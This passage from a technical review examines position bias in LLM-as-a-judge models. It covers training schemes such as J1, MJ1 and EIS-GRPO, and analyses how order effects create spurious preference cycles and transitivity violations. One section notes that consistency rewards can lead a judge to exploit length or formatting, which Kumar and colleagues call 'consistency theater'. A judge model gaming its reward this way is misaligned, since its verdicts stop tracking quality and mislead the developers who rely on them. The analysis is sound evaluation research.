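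*J1* tested the effect of showing a judge each pair in both orders during reinforcement learning. It trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 22,000 synthetic pairs, 17,000 from chat prompts and 5,000 from maths problems. One version saw each pair in a random order and the other saw both orders. This made almost no difference on the largest test, PPE Correctness, which has 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions. Swapping the answers changed the verdict on 36.7% of pairs after random-order training and 36.8% after training on both orders. On JudgeBench, which has 350 difficult pairs written by GPT-4o, training on both orders reduced the share from 32.9% to 27.7%, but that is a difference of only about 18 pairs, so the result is less reliable.

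### A loss on disagreement

The two orders can also share a loss term. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, put both orders of a pair in the same batch and penalise the gap between the judge's answers. Let p(a,b) be the probability that the judge picks a when a comes first, and p(b,a) the probability that it picks b when b comes first. For each pair, the loss is:

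L = L_ce + 0.1 × [p(a,b) − (1 − p(b,a))]²

L_ce is the cross-entropy loss on the human label, averaged over the two orders. The bracket is the change in a's chance of winning when the responses swap positions. For the example judge it is 0.881 − 0.269 = 0.612, which makes the penalty 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.037. The judge's cross-entropy is 0.72, so the penalty is a small part of the loss. Xu, Zuo and colleagues chose a low weight to preserve some difference between positions. The penalty does not depend on the label, so it is zero even for a wrong verdict if a's chance of winning is the same in both orders.

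They trained an in-house model on 261,760 human-labelled pairs. On test pairs similar to the training data, its accuracy was 68.3% in one order and 68.4% in the other. On pairs from a different source, it was 74.4% and 70.5%, so the verdict must have changed on at least 3.9% of those pairs. They did not train a version without the penalty or report how often verdicts changed, so we can't tell how much the penalty helped.

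In addition to this training, they run both orders and average the probabilities when the judge supplies rewards. This averaging raised accuracy to 69.5% on the familiar test pairs, so the judge still made somewhat different errors in the two orders.

### Rewarding a verdict only if both orders are right

Many recent judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, and developers train them with reinforcement learning, often using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes several outputs, and each one receives a reward. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

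The simplest reward for a judge is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. *J1* also tried a stricter version that gives 1 only if the verdicts in both orders are correct. Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, adapted the idea for a judge of images. They give 1 for a correct verdict and another 1 if the preference reverses properly when the responses are swapped, whether or not the verdict is correct.

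Suppose a judge picks the better response in the original order but not after the swap. The schemes pay:

| Outcome | Each verdict on its own | J1's consistency reward | MJ1, for the original verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Right only in the original order | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Right only after the swap | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Wrong in both orders | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 |

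The example is in the second row. Scoring each verdict on its own still pays for the correct one, even if the judge got it by always choosing the first slot. J1's consistency reward pays nothing. MJ1 pays the same for this outcome as for being wrong in both orders. (MJ1 adds up to 0.2 for correct formatting, which the table leaves out.)

*J1* compared its versions on the same two benchmarks. Single-call accuracy here is the average of the accuracies in the two orders, and all figures are percentages:

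| Judge | PPE, single call | PPE, right in both | PPE, verdict changes | JudgeBench, right in both | JudgeBench, verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before training | 54.4 | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| 8B, one random order | 58.0 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| 8B, both orders | 58.8 | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| 8B, consistency reward | 58.3 | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
| 70B, both orders | 72.6 | 61.2 | 21.9 | 60.0 | 20.6 |

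The consistency reward reduced the share of changed verdicts on PPE Correctness by 8 percentage points but didn't improve single-call accuracy. The 70-billion-parameter judge, trained without that reward, changed its verdict less often than the 8-billion-parameter judge trained with it. A stronger base model seems to help more than the choice of reward.

On JudgeBench, the consistency reward made little difference to the share of changed verdicts. Training on both orders gave accuracies of 63.1% in one order and 51.4% in the other. With the consistency reward, they were 52.3% and 64.6%. The gap stayed about the same size but changed direction, which suggests that a bias towards one slot became a bias towards the other. *J1* always used the most likely output in these tests, so random variation between calls can't explain much of this.

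Kumar and colleagues used a consistency reward in training Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a vision-language model, on 70,000 pairs. Its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a test of image judges, rose from 58.5% to 77.0%, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's 76.3%. That gain also reflects supervised training and a prompt that makes the judge describe the images before comparing them, and no version was trained without the reward for comparison. The most direct evidence on position comes from training, where the model chose response A about twice as often as B before the reward, despite balanced labels, and about equally often afterwards. However, a model can choose A and B equally often and still change its verdict on individual pairs when their order is swapped.

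MJ1's swap is also only partial. To save computation, the swapped run reuses the judge's descriptions of the images and its checks of each response's claims, with the labels A and B exchanged. The model rewrites only the final evaluation and the scores. If the original order distorted the descriptions, the swapped run has the same distortion, and the consistency reward can't detect it.

### Comparing the two orders during training

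Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, argue that duplicating the data in both orders does not link the two orders of a pair. In GRPO, each order is a separate prompt with its own group of outputs, and the algorithm compares an output only with others in the same group. If a judge always picks the first response and writes 16 verdicts in each order, all 16 are right when the better response comes first and all 16 are wrong when it comes second. Every output in a group then has the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

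Their algorithm, Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO), treats the two orders as versions of the same prompt:

1. Write the prompt in both orders and change the correct label to match (A in one order, B in the other).
2. Sample 16 outputs from each order and give each one a reward, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, plus or minus 0.5 for formatting.
3. Compute each output's advantage, A, from its reward, R, as the sum of a joint term and a within-order term.
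4. Update the model on each output together with the order that produced it.

The advantage is:

A = (R − mean of all 32) / (standard deviation of all 32) + (R − mean of its own 16) / (standard deviation of its own 16)

For the judge that always picks the first response shown, the joint term is +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one, so training now discourages the wrong verdicts.

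The joint term failed when Xu, Zhou and colleagues used it alone. They attribute this to its weaker reinforcement of correct verdicts where those are rarest. For example, if a judge is right 12 times out of 16 in one order and 4 times out of 16 in the other, a correct verdict in the weaker order gets 1.73 from the within-order term but only 1 from the joint term.

They trained CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to maths and reading-comprehension problems. They report position consistency and position-consistent accuracy, from which the other shares follow. On JudgeBench, in percent:

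| Training | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 19.7 | 31.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 42.9 | 20.0 | 37.1 |
| Direct preference optimization | 46.6 | 21.7 | 31.7 |
| GRPO, one order per pair, balanced labels | 52.0 | 21.4 | 26.6 |
| GRPO, both orders, same training time | 51.1 | 24.9 | 24.0 |
| GRPO, both orders, double training time | 51.7 | 26.0 | 22.3 |
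| Joint term only | 49.1 | 20.3 | 30.6 |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9 | 24.3 | 18.9 |

EIS-GRPO had the best position-consistent accuracy and the fewest changed verdicts, without extra training time. On ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 harder pairs that Xu, Zhou and colleagues built themselves, it raised position-consistent accuracy from 37.7% to 45.0% and reduced changed verdicts from 31.4% to 19.5%. Duplication with double the training time had 42.0% position-consistent accuracy and 22.1% changed verdicts.

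EIS-GRPO's lead over ordinary GRPO depends on the number of outputs per pair. With 16 or 24 outputs instead of 32, its position-consistent accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench was about 41%, no better than ordinary GRPO with balanced labels and 32 outputs. Accuracy rose by more than 4 points between 24 and 32 outputs but did not improve further with 64, where it was 44.7%. This pattern could partly reflect variation between training runs.

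It is also unclear why the joint term helps. In the simplest form of this training, subtracting the same number from every reward in one order doesn't change the average update, because a weaker push towards rare right verdicts offsets the stronger push away from common wrong ones. Including the other order's average should therefore mainly affect the noise in the updates, while the joint standard deviation affects their size. EIS-GRPO also never checks whether two verdicts agree. MJ1 subtracts an average reward pooled across both orders and has no within-order term, yet its judge still improved. The failure of the joint term alone may therefore be specific to J4R's setup.

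*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for the supervised result. Fine-tuning two Qwen3 models on human-labelled comparisons lowered their position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 50.0% to 43.7% for the smaller model and from 54.3% to 51.7% for the larger. Reinforcement learning on labelled data raised it slightly, to 51.1% and 55.4%.

### Consistent and wrong

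Training can turn an order-sensitive pair into one that the judge gets wrong in both orders. On JudgeBench, EIS-GRPO reduced the share of pairs whose verdict changed with the order by 12.3 points. The share right in both orders rose by 7.7 points and the share wrong in both by 4.6. Single-call accuracy therefore rose only from 64.7% to 66.3%, a gain of about five pairs out of 350. On ReasoningJudgeBench, it rose from 53.4% to 54.8%. With duplication and double the training time, the share right in both orders on JudgeBench rose by 2.6 points and the share wrong in both by 6.3, so single-call accuracy fell to 62.9%.

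Position-consistent accuracy can rise a lot even when the judge barely improves at identifying the better response. Training for consistency does little for a benchmark that averages many verdicts with the responses shown in random order. It is more useful when individual verdicts matter, as long as the consistent errors do no more harm than the inconsistent ones did.

The consistency rewards can encourage consistent guessing. Suppose a judge can't tell which of two responses is better, and length is unrelated to quality. If each verdict is rewarded separately, the judge averages 0.5 per verdict whether it always picks the first slot, tosses a coin or always picks the longer response. J1's consistency reward averages 0 for always picking the first slot, 0.25 for independent coin tosses and 0.5 for always picking the longer response. MJ1's rewards average 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for the same three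 strategies. Both schemes give the highest average reward to a rule that depends on the text and not on its position, even if the rule doesn't help identify the better response.

Whether judges learn such rules in practice is an open question. Kumar and colleagues name length, fluency and formatting as features a judge could exploit, and they acknowledge that a model might learn "consistency theater", meaning verdicts that reverse correctly without drawing on the images. Neither *J1* nor *MJ1* measures whether the consistency reward makes a judge rely more on length. J4R offers some indirect reassurance, because position-consistent accuracy rose on ReasoningJudgeBench, where Xu, Zhou and colleagues chose the right and wrong answers closest in length, so a preference for longer answers should gain little. *FairJudge* (2026) addresses the problem directly by training against cues such as position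 and length before rewarding any kind of consistency.

The risk is greater without human labels. ConsistRM samples eight verdicts on a pair, combines their average with the labels it gave the same pair in earlier rounds, and treats the result as the correct answer. Liang and colleagues cite a warning from earlier work that majority votes can produce a spurious consensus when the outputs are highly correlated. Position bias can cause such correlation. A judge that strongly favours the first slot will give the same verdict all eight times, and a bias that lasts through training will also affect the earlier labels. ConsistRM nevertheless reached a position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench of 56.1% with the smaller Qwen3 model and 56.9% with the larger, both higher than the versions trained on human labels. So the problem doesn't always outweigh the benefits, at least when the starting judge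 is fairly consistent.

### Harder and less familiar tasks

Training a judge on one kind of problem may not make it consistent on others. Xu, Zhou and colleagues tested 11 judges, including some that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, and found them much less consistent on JudgeBench than on three easier test sets covering chat, long answers and summaries. This is expected, because position overturns a weak preference more easily than a strong one.

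J4R's gains were largest on problems like those it trained on. Its position-consistent accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench was 10.8 points higher than CompassJudger-7B's in maths and 8.9 points higher in multi-step reasoning. Almost half the multi-step reasoning pairs come from the same reading-comprehension data set as the training problems. The gain was 4.3 points in both specialist knowledge and everyday reasoning. Outside reasoning, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on a test of helpfulness and safety, and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers, but rose from 64.2% to 66.9% on summaries. The same training improved all three scores when it started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a weaker judge.

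A more capable model may also be more consistent without special training. OpenAI's o1, with only a prompt, picked the same response in both orders on 87.5% of the ReasoningJudgeBench pairs, compared with about 81% for J4R.

### Scoring each response alone

A developer who wants to avoid position bias altogether can train a judge that reads one response at a time. *J1* trained such a judge on the same pairwise data. The judge writes its reasoning about the response and scores the response from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.1. It receives a reward of 1 for a pair if it scores the better response higher.

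*J1* compares ties between the two scores with the changed verdicts of a pairwise judge and counts neither as correct. The half-credit columns below show the accuracy if a tie counts as half a correct answer. For the pairwise judges, this is the single-call accuracy. The 8B pairwise judge is the one with the consistency reward, and all figures are percentages:

| Judge | PPE, right | PPE, changes or ties | PPE, half credit | JudgeBench, right | JudgeBench, changes or ties | JudgeBench, half credit |
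|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, 8B | 43.9 | 28.7 | 58.3 | 45.4 | 26.0 | 58.5 |
| Separate scores, 8B | 53.8 | 9.4 | 58.5 | 57.7 | 8.0 | 61.7 |
| Pairwise, 70B | 61.2 | 21.9 | 72.6 | 60.0 | 20.6 | 70.8 |
| Separate scores, 70B | 65.0 | 13.7 | 71.9 | 60.0 | 16.6 | 68.3 |

The small separate scorer leads by 10 to 12 points on *J1*'s measure. With half credit, most of that lead disappears, and the larger pairwise judge comes out slightly ahead. The separate scorer's main advantage is that it gives a usable verdict more often. When it can't distinguish two responses, it reports a tie instead of a verdict that depends on their order. The larger scorer produced more ties than the small one, so increasing model size doesn't necessarily reduce ties.

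Separate scoring did worse on PPE Preference, which consists of human choices between chat answers. The 70B scorer agreed with the human choice on 50.6% of pairs, against 66.3% for the pairwise judge. Averaging 32 scores for each response raised the scorer's agreement to 65.1%, while a majority of 32 pairwise verdicts reached 67.0%. Averages are rarely equal, so ties between single scores probably caused much of the original gap. Averaging takes a lot of compute, because the scorer must generate 64 outputs to compare two responses.

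Xu, Zuo and colleagues found a clearer advantage for reading the responses together. With both orders averaged, their pairwise judge beat a scorer that reads each response separately, by 69.5% to 65.8% on familiar data and by 74.4% to 70.9% on unfamiliar data. But a single call in the less favourable order got 70.5% on the unfamiliar data, slightly below the scorer. They also trained a separate scorer to reproduce the pairwise judge's preferences and found it inaccurate, which they attribute to the fact that it can't compare the two responses directly.

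Pairwise data can still improve a judge that scores responses one at a time. Zangooei and colleagues took responses labelled as meeting or failing a criterion, such as factual correctness, and for each one generated a similar response to the same query with the opposite label. They kept a pair only if a second model judged it correctly in both orders. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on only the single responses gave an average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 87.9 over six criteria, and adding the pairs raised it to 90.4. The trained judge reads only one response at a time, so it has no position bias. They tested yes-or-no criteria, which are simpler than overall quality.

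The final version of *J1*, from 2026, also combines the two formats, training a 32-billion-parameter judge both to compare pairs and to score single responses. *J1* reports that this judge outperformed judges trained on either format alone. The two formats can still disagree. *FairJudge* explicitly rewards agreement between them, yet its 8-billion-parameter judge reached only 65.5% consistency between its separate scores and its pairwise verdicts on the project's own benchmark.

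## How position bias produces false preference cycles

A judge can rank three responses consistently and still report a preference cycle, because position bias overturns some of its preferences. The simplest case is a judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model with an order term, a constant bonus b for the first slot, and always gives its more likely verdict. When it reads i before j, it picks i if

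s(i) − s(j) + b > 0

and otherwise picks j. A positive b favours the first slot, as most of the judges did in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the paper that introduced MT-Bench. A negative b gives the same results with the slots exchanged.

### A cycle from consistent scores

Suppose A scores 0.4, B scores 0.2 and C scores 0. With b = 0.5, the bonus is larger than every gap between the scores, so all three pairs are order-sensitive and the first response always wins. If the evaluator lists the pairs as (A,B), (B,C) and (C,A), each response comes first once:

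A before B: 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so A wins

B before C: 0.2 − 0 + 0.5 = 0.7, so B wins

C before A: 0 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, so C wins

These verdicts form a strict cycle, although the scores rank A above B above C. Swapping the order of the responses in all three pairs reverses the cycle.

With b = 0.3, only the adjacent pairs, A–B and B–C, are order-sensitive. A beats C in either order because their gap is 0.4, so the listing above now gives A over B over C. A different listing still produces a cycle. If B comes before A and C comes before B, then B beats A and C beats B, each with a total of 0.1, and A still beats C.

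The score differences cancel out around the loop, so in the first example the three totals add up to 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.5, which is three times the bonus. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, call three items consistent if their differences add up to zero around the loop, as differences between scores always do. One of their examples combines a ranking with equal steps of size α and a pure cycle of strength β, and the combined preferences are cyclic when β is more than twice α. The biased judge's preferences have the same form, with α = 0.2 and β = b, so this listing produces a strict cycle once b exceeds 0.4. Their method, applied to these three comparisons alone, would attribute the whole bonus to cyclic preferences.

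### How often random order produces a cycle

If the evaluator draws the order of each pair at random, three responses can appear in eight equally likely combinations of orders. For a judge with consistent scores and a constant bonus, the chances are:

| Order-sensitive pairs | Example | Correct ranking | Wrong ranking | Strict cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | b = 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | b = 0.2, with B's score raised to 0.3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
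| 2 | b = 0.3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | b = 0.5 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/4 |

The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so A–C is order-sensitive only if the other two pairs are as well. If only one pair is order-sensitive, it must therefore be A–B or B–C. If it is A–B, C loses to both A and B whichever of them wins, so there is no cycle. If two pairs are order-sensitive, A always beats C, and a cycle occurs only if B beats A and C beats B, which happens a quarter of the time. If all three are order-sensitive, all eight sets of winners are equally likely, and two of them are cycles.

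A judge that tosses a coin for every verdict also produces all eight sets equally often, so its cycle rate is 1/4. A reported rate of strict cycles is therefore best compared with 25%, not 100%. A judge with a cycle rate of 20% does only slightly better than a coin. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) reports cycles in 639 of 82,160 triads (sets of three items), or 0.8%.

Position bias can affect verdicts even when the cycle rate is low. When all three pairs are order-sensitive, a wrong ranking is two and a half times as likely as a cycle, and the three verdicts alone are not enough to detect the error.

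A swap test gives an upper bound on how many cycles a constant bonus can explain. If a share q of all pairs is order-sensitive, a triad contains 3q such pairs on average, so at most 3q/2 of the triads can contain two or more. A quarter of those produce a cycle, so the expected cycle rate is at most 3q/8. For a judge with 90% position consistency, q is 0.1 and the bound is 3.75%. If the observed rate is clearly higher, something else must contribute, such as noise, cyclic preferences or an order effect that varies between pairs.

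An order effect that varies between pairs can produce more cycles than a constant one. Suppose A beats B and B beats C in both orders, but the order effect on A–C is large enough to make that pair order-sensitive. If the order is random, C beats A with probability 1/2, which completes a cycle. The limit therefore rises from 3q/8 to 3q/2, or 15% at 90% position consistency. Some judges' order effects do vary between pairs, so the 3q/8 limit may not hold for them.

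Noise can produce just as many cycles as position bias. If the scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 are in log-odds and the judge samples its verdicts at temperature 1, its verdicts form a strict cycle on 24% of attempts even with no position bias. The differences between the scores are so small that each verdict is almost random.

### The same judge after correction

Scoring both orders removes the false cycles, but the result depends on how the evaluator combines the two verdicts:

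| Rule | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call per pair, random order | strict cycle 1/4 of the time | strict cycle 1/4 of the time |
| Average the log-odds | A over B over C | A over B over C |
| Count conflicts as ties | A ties B, B ties C, A beats C | all three tie |

Averaging the log-odds cancels the bonus. It leaves preferences of 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.4 for A over C, which restores the ranking.

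Counting conflicts as ties also eliminates strict cycles for this judge, since a response that wins in both orders must have the higher score. With b = 0.3, the result is still intransitive because A ties B and B ties C, but A beats C. Many metrics count this as a violation, and it occurs every time, whereas the strict cycle occurred in only a quarter of cases.

The tie rule produces a violation when exactly two of the three pairs are order-sensitive. Suppose 12% of triads have two order-sensitive pairs and 4% have three. Judging each pair once in a random order produces strict cycles in a quarter of these triads, or 4% of all triads. Counting conflicts as ties eliminates the strict cycles but produces tie-type violations in 12% of all triads. A metric that counts both kinds of violation would therefore triple after the correction.

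A larger bias can also make the judge look more consistent. At b = 0.5 every pair is a tie, so there is no violation, but the verdicts contain no information about the ranking.

Position bias can create tie-type violations even after averaging. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, average the judge's probabilities over both orders and treat a result between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. With the same log-odds scores and a larger bonus of b = 2, the average probability is 0.521 for A over B and for B over C, both ties, but 0.542 for A over C, a win. Without position bias, the same scores would give 0.550, 0.550 and 0.599, with no ties and no violation. The bias pulls the averages towards 0.5, so the two smaller preferences fall inside the tie band. Averaging log-odds before applying the band would prevent this.

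### Semiorders

A coherent judge can still produce intransitive ties. A person may not be able to taste the difference between 7 and 8 grams of sugar, or between 8 and 9, but still prefer 9 grams to 7. In 1956 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce introduced semiorders to describe such preferences. In a semiorder, each item has a score, and the chooser prefers one item to another only if its score is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Smaller differences leave the chooser indifferent. Strict preference is transitive, but indifference need not be.

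If the evaluator counts conflicts as ties, a judge with consistent scores and a constant bonus b behaves exactly like this kind of chooser, with b as the threshold. But Luce's threshold is the smallest difference a person can notice, while this judge gives A and B different scores, and the result is a tie only because its position bias is larger than that difference.

Not every violation involving a tie fits a semiorder. If A beats B and B beats C, A's score must exceed C's by more than two thresholds, so A can't tie C. That makes it useful to separate the possible results. Three pairs, each with a win, a loss or a tie, have 27 possible outcomes:

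| Type | Example | Outcomes | Fits a semiorder | Coin-tossing judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive | A beats B and C, B ties C | 13 | yes | 41% |
| Two ties and a win | A ties B, B ties C, A beats C | 6 | yes | 38% |
| Two wins in a row and a tie | A beats B, B beats C, A ties C | 6 | no | 19% |
| Strict cycle | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 2 | no | 3% |

The last column shows results for a judge that picks a winner at random on each call, with the evaluator running both orders and counting conflicts as ties. Half of the pairs are ties, so strict cycles fall from 25% to 3%, but 59% of triads violate transitivity in some way. The 25% baseline therefore applies only to strict cycles in verdicts without ties.

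### Choices that change the reported rate

Two papers can report quite different violation rates for the same judge. The rate depends on the order of presentation, the rule for handling conflicts, the width of any tie band, which violations the paper counts and how many responses it checks at once.

A fixed order of presentation can hide position bias completely or turn it into cycles. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that judges each pair once, with the lower-numbered item first. A judge that always picked the first item would rank the items by number and score 100% on transitivity. On summaries from the SummEval data set, Mistral-7B had the second-highest transitivity of the ten models tested, at 95.1%, but it picked the same summary after the order was swapped on only 59.9% of pairs.

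When Mistral-7B wrote out its reasoning first, its transitivity fell to 64.7%, although its position consistency rose slightly, to 65.3%. The drop could mean that much of the original transitivity came from the fixed order, but noise added by the reasoning could also explain it.

Position bias can raise the cycle rate in *EigenBench* (2025), which defines that rate on the comparisons (j,k), (k,l) and (l,j). The first label in each pair appears to be the response shown first. If so, a judge that always picks the first response has a cycle rate of 100%. *EigenBench* also reports each judge's order bias, which helps readers recognise such cases.

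Papers differ in which violations of transitivity they count. *EigenBench*'s cycle rate covers only strict cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues count all 14 intransitive outcomes possible among three responses, although two of the 14 patterns they list are transitive, probably because of misprints. Wang and colleagues require A to beat C whenever A beats B and B beats or ties C. This shorter rule flags the same 14 outcomes when applied to every ordering of the three responses.

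In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) also count all 14, but they use different terms from those here. Their "circular inconsistency" includes two wins in a row followed by a tie, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean many strict cycles. Their "inequality inconsistency" is two ties and a win. Their baseline judges each pair in both orders and records conflicts as ties, which turns position bias into tie-type violations. They trace most of their violations to ties.

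The width of the tie band can change which judge looks more consistent. For one set of three models, Xu, Ruis and colleagues found violations on 22.48% of instructions with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and 5.96% with GPT-4-Turbo. Without the band, the rates were 0.25% and 1.24%, so GPT-3.5-Turbo looked more consistent. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts depend so heavily on position that its averaged preferences cluster near 0.5, and the band turns many of them into ties.

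The same paper offers a measure that avoids the threshold. It uses the Bradley-Terry model to predict each pair's win rate from the other two pairs, then measures the divergence between the predicted and observed rates. The printed formula for the prediction has a sign reversed. Position bias affects this measure too, because averaging probabilities over both orders distorts the gaps between scores. Even a judge with perfectly consistent scores would therefore get a value above zero.

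*TrustJudge* reports the share of groups of four or five responses that contain at least one violation. This share tends to rise with group size because larger groups contain more triads: a group of four has four, and a group of five has ten. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the baseline rate was 7.23% for groups of four and 15.22% for groups of five.

Chance levels rise even faster. For a coin-tossing judge without ties, 25% of groups of three contain a strict cycle, compared with 62.5% of groups of four and 88% of groups of five. Liu and colleagues report the reverse, the share of groups without a cycle, so on their five-item measure a coin would score 12%. (They give the number of possible sets of verdicts on K items as 2^K, but it is 2^(K(K−1)/2), or 1,024 for five items, of which 120 are rankings.)

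**Scale.** Some papers report Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, ζ, instead of a cycle rate. It is 1 minus the number of strict cycles of three items divided by the largest number possible. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, rewrite it in terms of r, the share of triads that are cyclic:

ζ = 1 − r × 4(n − 2)/(n + 1) for an odd number of items n

ζ = 1 − r × 4(n − 1)/(n + 2) for an even n

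The multiplier approaches 4 as n grows, so ζ is close to 0 for a coin-tossing judge with many items. The same judge would average a ζ of 0.25 with only ten items. Denney and DiGiuseppe's rate of 0.8% cyclic triads corresponds to a ζ of 0.97, because the multiplier for their 80 items is about 3.9.

Even ζ = 1 doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking. Pokharel and colleagues describe a method that draws a random ranking on each run and uses it to answer every comparison. Its verdicts within a run never form a cycle, but its ranking changes from run to run. They recommend also checking how well the rankings from separate runs agree. In their tests on allocating housing and prioritising emergency patients, a Llama model had the highest ζ, but a Qwen model's rankings agreed best between runs. A judge that always picks the item in the first slot would behave like the random method if the evaluator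 renumbered the items before each run and listed the lower number first.

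## How much measured intransitivity position bias accounts for

Position bias can turn a consistent ranking into a cycle, but that doesn't show how many of the reported transitivity violations arose this way. Finding out would require having one judge compare the same responses with and without a correction for order, and counting strict cycles separately from violations that involve a tie. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Xu and colleagues, comes closest to doing this.

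### Two GPT judges on AlpacaEval

Xu and colleagues took the published answers of 20 chat models to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. They used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, both at temperature 0 and both now several generations old. Each judge read each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four resulting probabilities before applying their tie band (0.475 to 0.525).

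They examined four sets of three models in detail. The table gives the number of instructions, out of 805, on which the judge's preferences violated transitivity. Without the tie band, almost every violation is a strict cycle, because an average of exactly 0.5 is very rare.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, no band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
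| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 32 | 2 | 172 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 48 | 10 | 181 | 2 |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 32 | 8 | 184 | 15 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, early GPT-4 | 68 | 23 | 168 | 16 |

The models in the first row are far apart in quality, with AlpacaEval win rates of 51%, 27% and 15%. Those in the last row are close, at 27%, 26% and 22%. GPT-4-Turbo's violations were most common on the closely matched models, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's were about equally common in every row.

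GPT-3.5-Turbo is much more sensitive to order than GPT-4-Turbo. On over 96% of instructions, the order changed the winner of at least one of the three pairs. Yet across the four sets, the two judges produced almost the same number of strict cycles, 42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 43 for GPT-4-Turbo, or 1.3% of instructions. Xu and colleagues suggest that once averaging has removed the effect of position, other fixed biases decide GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, even though it judges poorly.

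### Why 67 to 1 overstates the role of order

For the closely matched models, Xu and colleagues also divided the instructions by whether order had changed any winner. GPT-4-Turbo picked the same three winners in both orders on 217 instructions, and only 1 of these (0.5%) had a violation. Order changed at least one winner on the other 588 instructions, and 67 of these (11.4%) had a violation.

The results do not show that position bias caused 67 of the 68 violations, because the researchers had already averaged the two orders. Averaging probabilities never changes which response the preference part d favours. If the bias toward the first slot is the same whichever response is in it, it cannot produce a strict cycle after averaging. The 23 strict cycles that remain without the tie band must come from something else, such as noise between calls, cyclic preferences, or an order effect that depends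 on the text.

At least 45 of the 68 violations involve a tie. Position bias can produce such violations because it pulls the averages towards 0.5. However, the definitions almost guarantee that violations involving a tie fall in the order-sensitive group, because when the same response wins in both orders, the average lies inside the tie band only if both of the winner's probabilities are between 0.50 and 0.55.

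Order-sensitive pairs also tend to be close pairs. When d is small, a little noise or a small cyclic component can change its sign. We would therefore expect more cycles among order-sensitive pairs even if order did not cause them. Xu and colleagues also found that violations became more common as the judge's probabilities shifted more between orders, but this comparison has the same weakness. A better test would hold the quality gap fixed and vary the order effect.

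Their comparison of two ways to handle order is more direct. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging both orders gave 17% to 44% fewer violations than a single call in a random order, depending on the set of models. The reduction was smallest for the closely matched models, which had 68 violations with averaging, implying about 82 with a single call.

Even this range is hard to interpret as the share of intransitivity due to position. Averaging four calls also removes some noise, which makes the effect of order look larger. But averaging can also replace a strict cycle with a tie-type violation, which leaves the count unchanged. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, violations rose slightly because averaging turned many of its near-certain verdicts into ties.

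### Reasoning reduced order effects but increased violations

Xu and colleagues tried six prompts with GPT-4-Turbo on the closely matched models. Some asked for reasoning before the verdict, some supplied a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the answer, and some let the judge declare a tie:

| Prompt | Same winner in both orders | Violations, tie band | Violations, no band |
|---|---|---|---|
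| Verdict only | 60% of pairs | 68 | 23 |
| Verdict only, with checklist | 59% | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning | 71% | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning, with checklist | 68% | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning, ties allowed | 61% | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning, with checklist, ties allowed | 58% | 193 | 139 |

With reasoning, the judge depended less on order, but its transitivity violations more than doubled. Reducing position bias therefore does not necessarily reduce intransitivity. Adding a checklist to the reasoning led to even more violations. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out the judge's own hidden criteria, which may conflict with the checklist.

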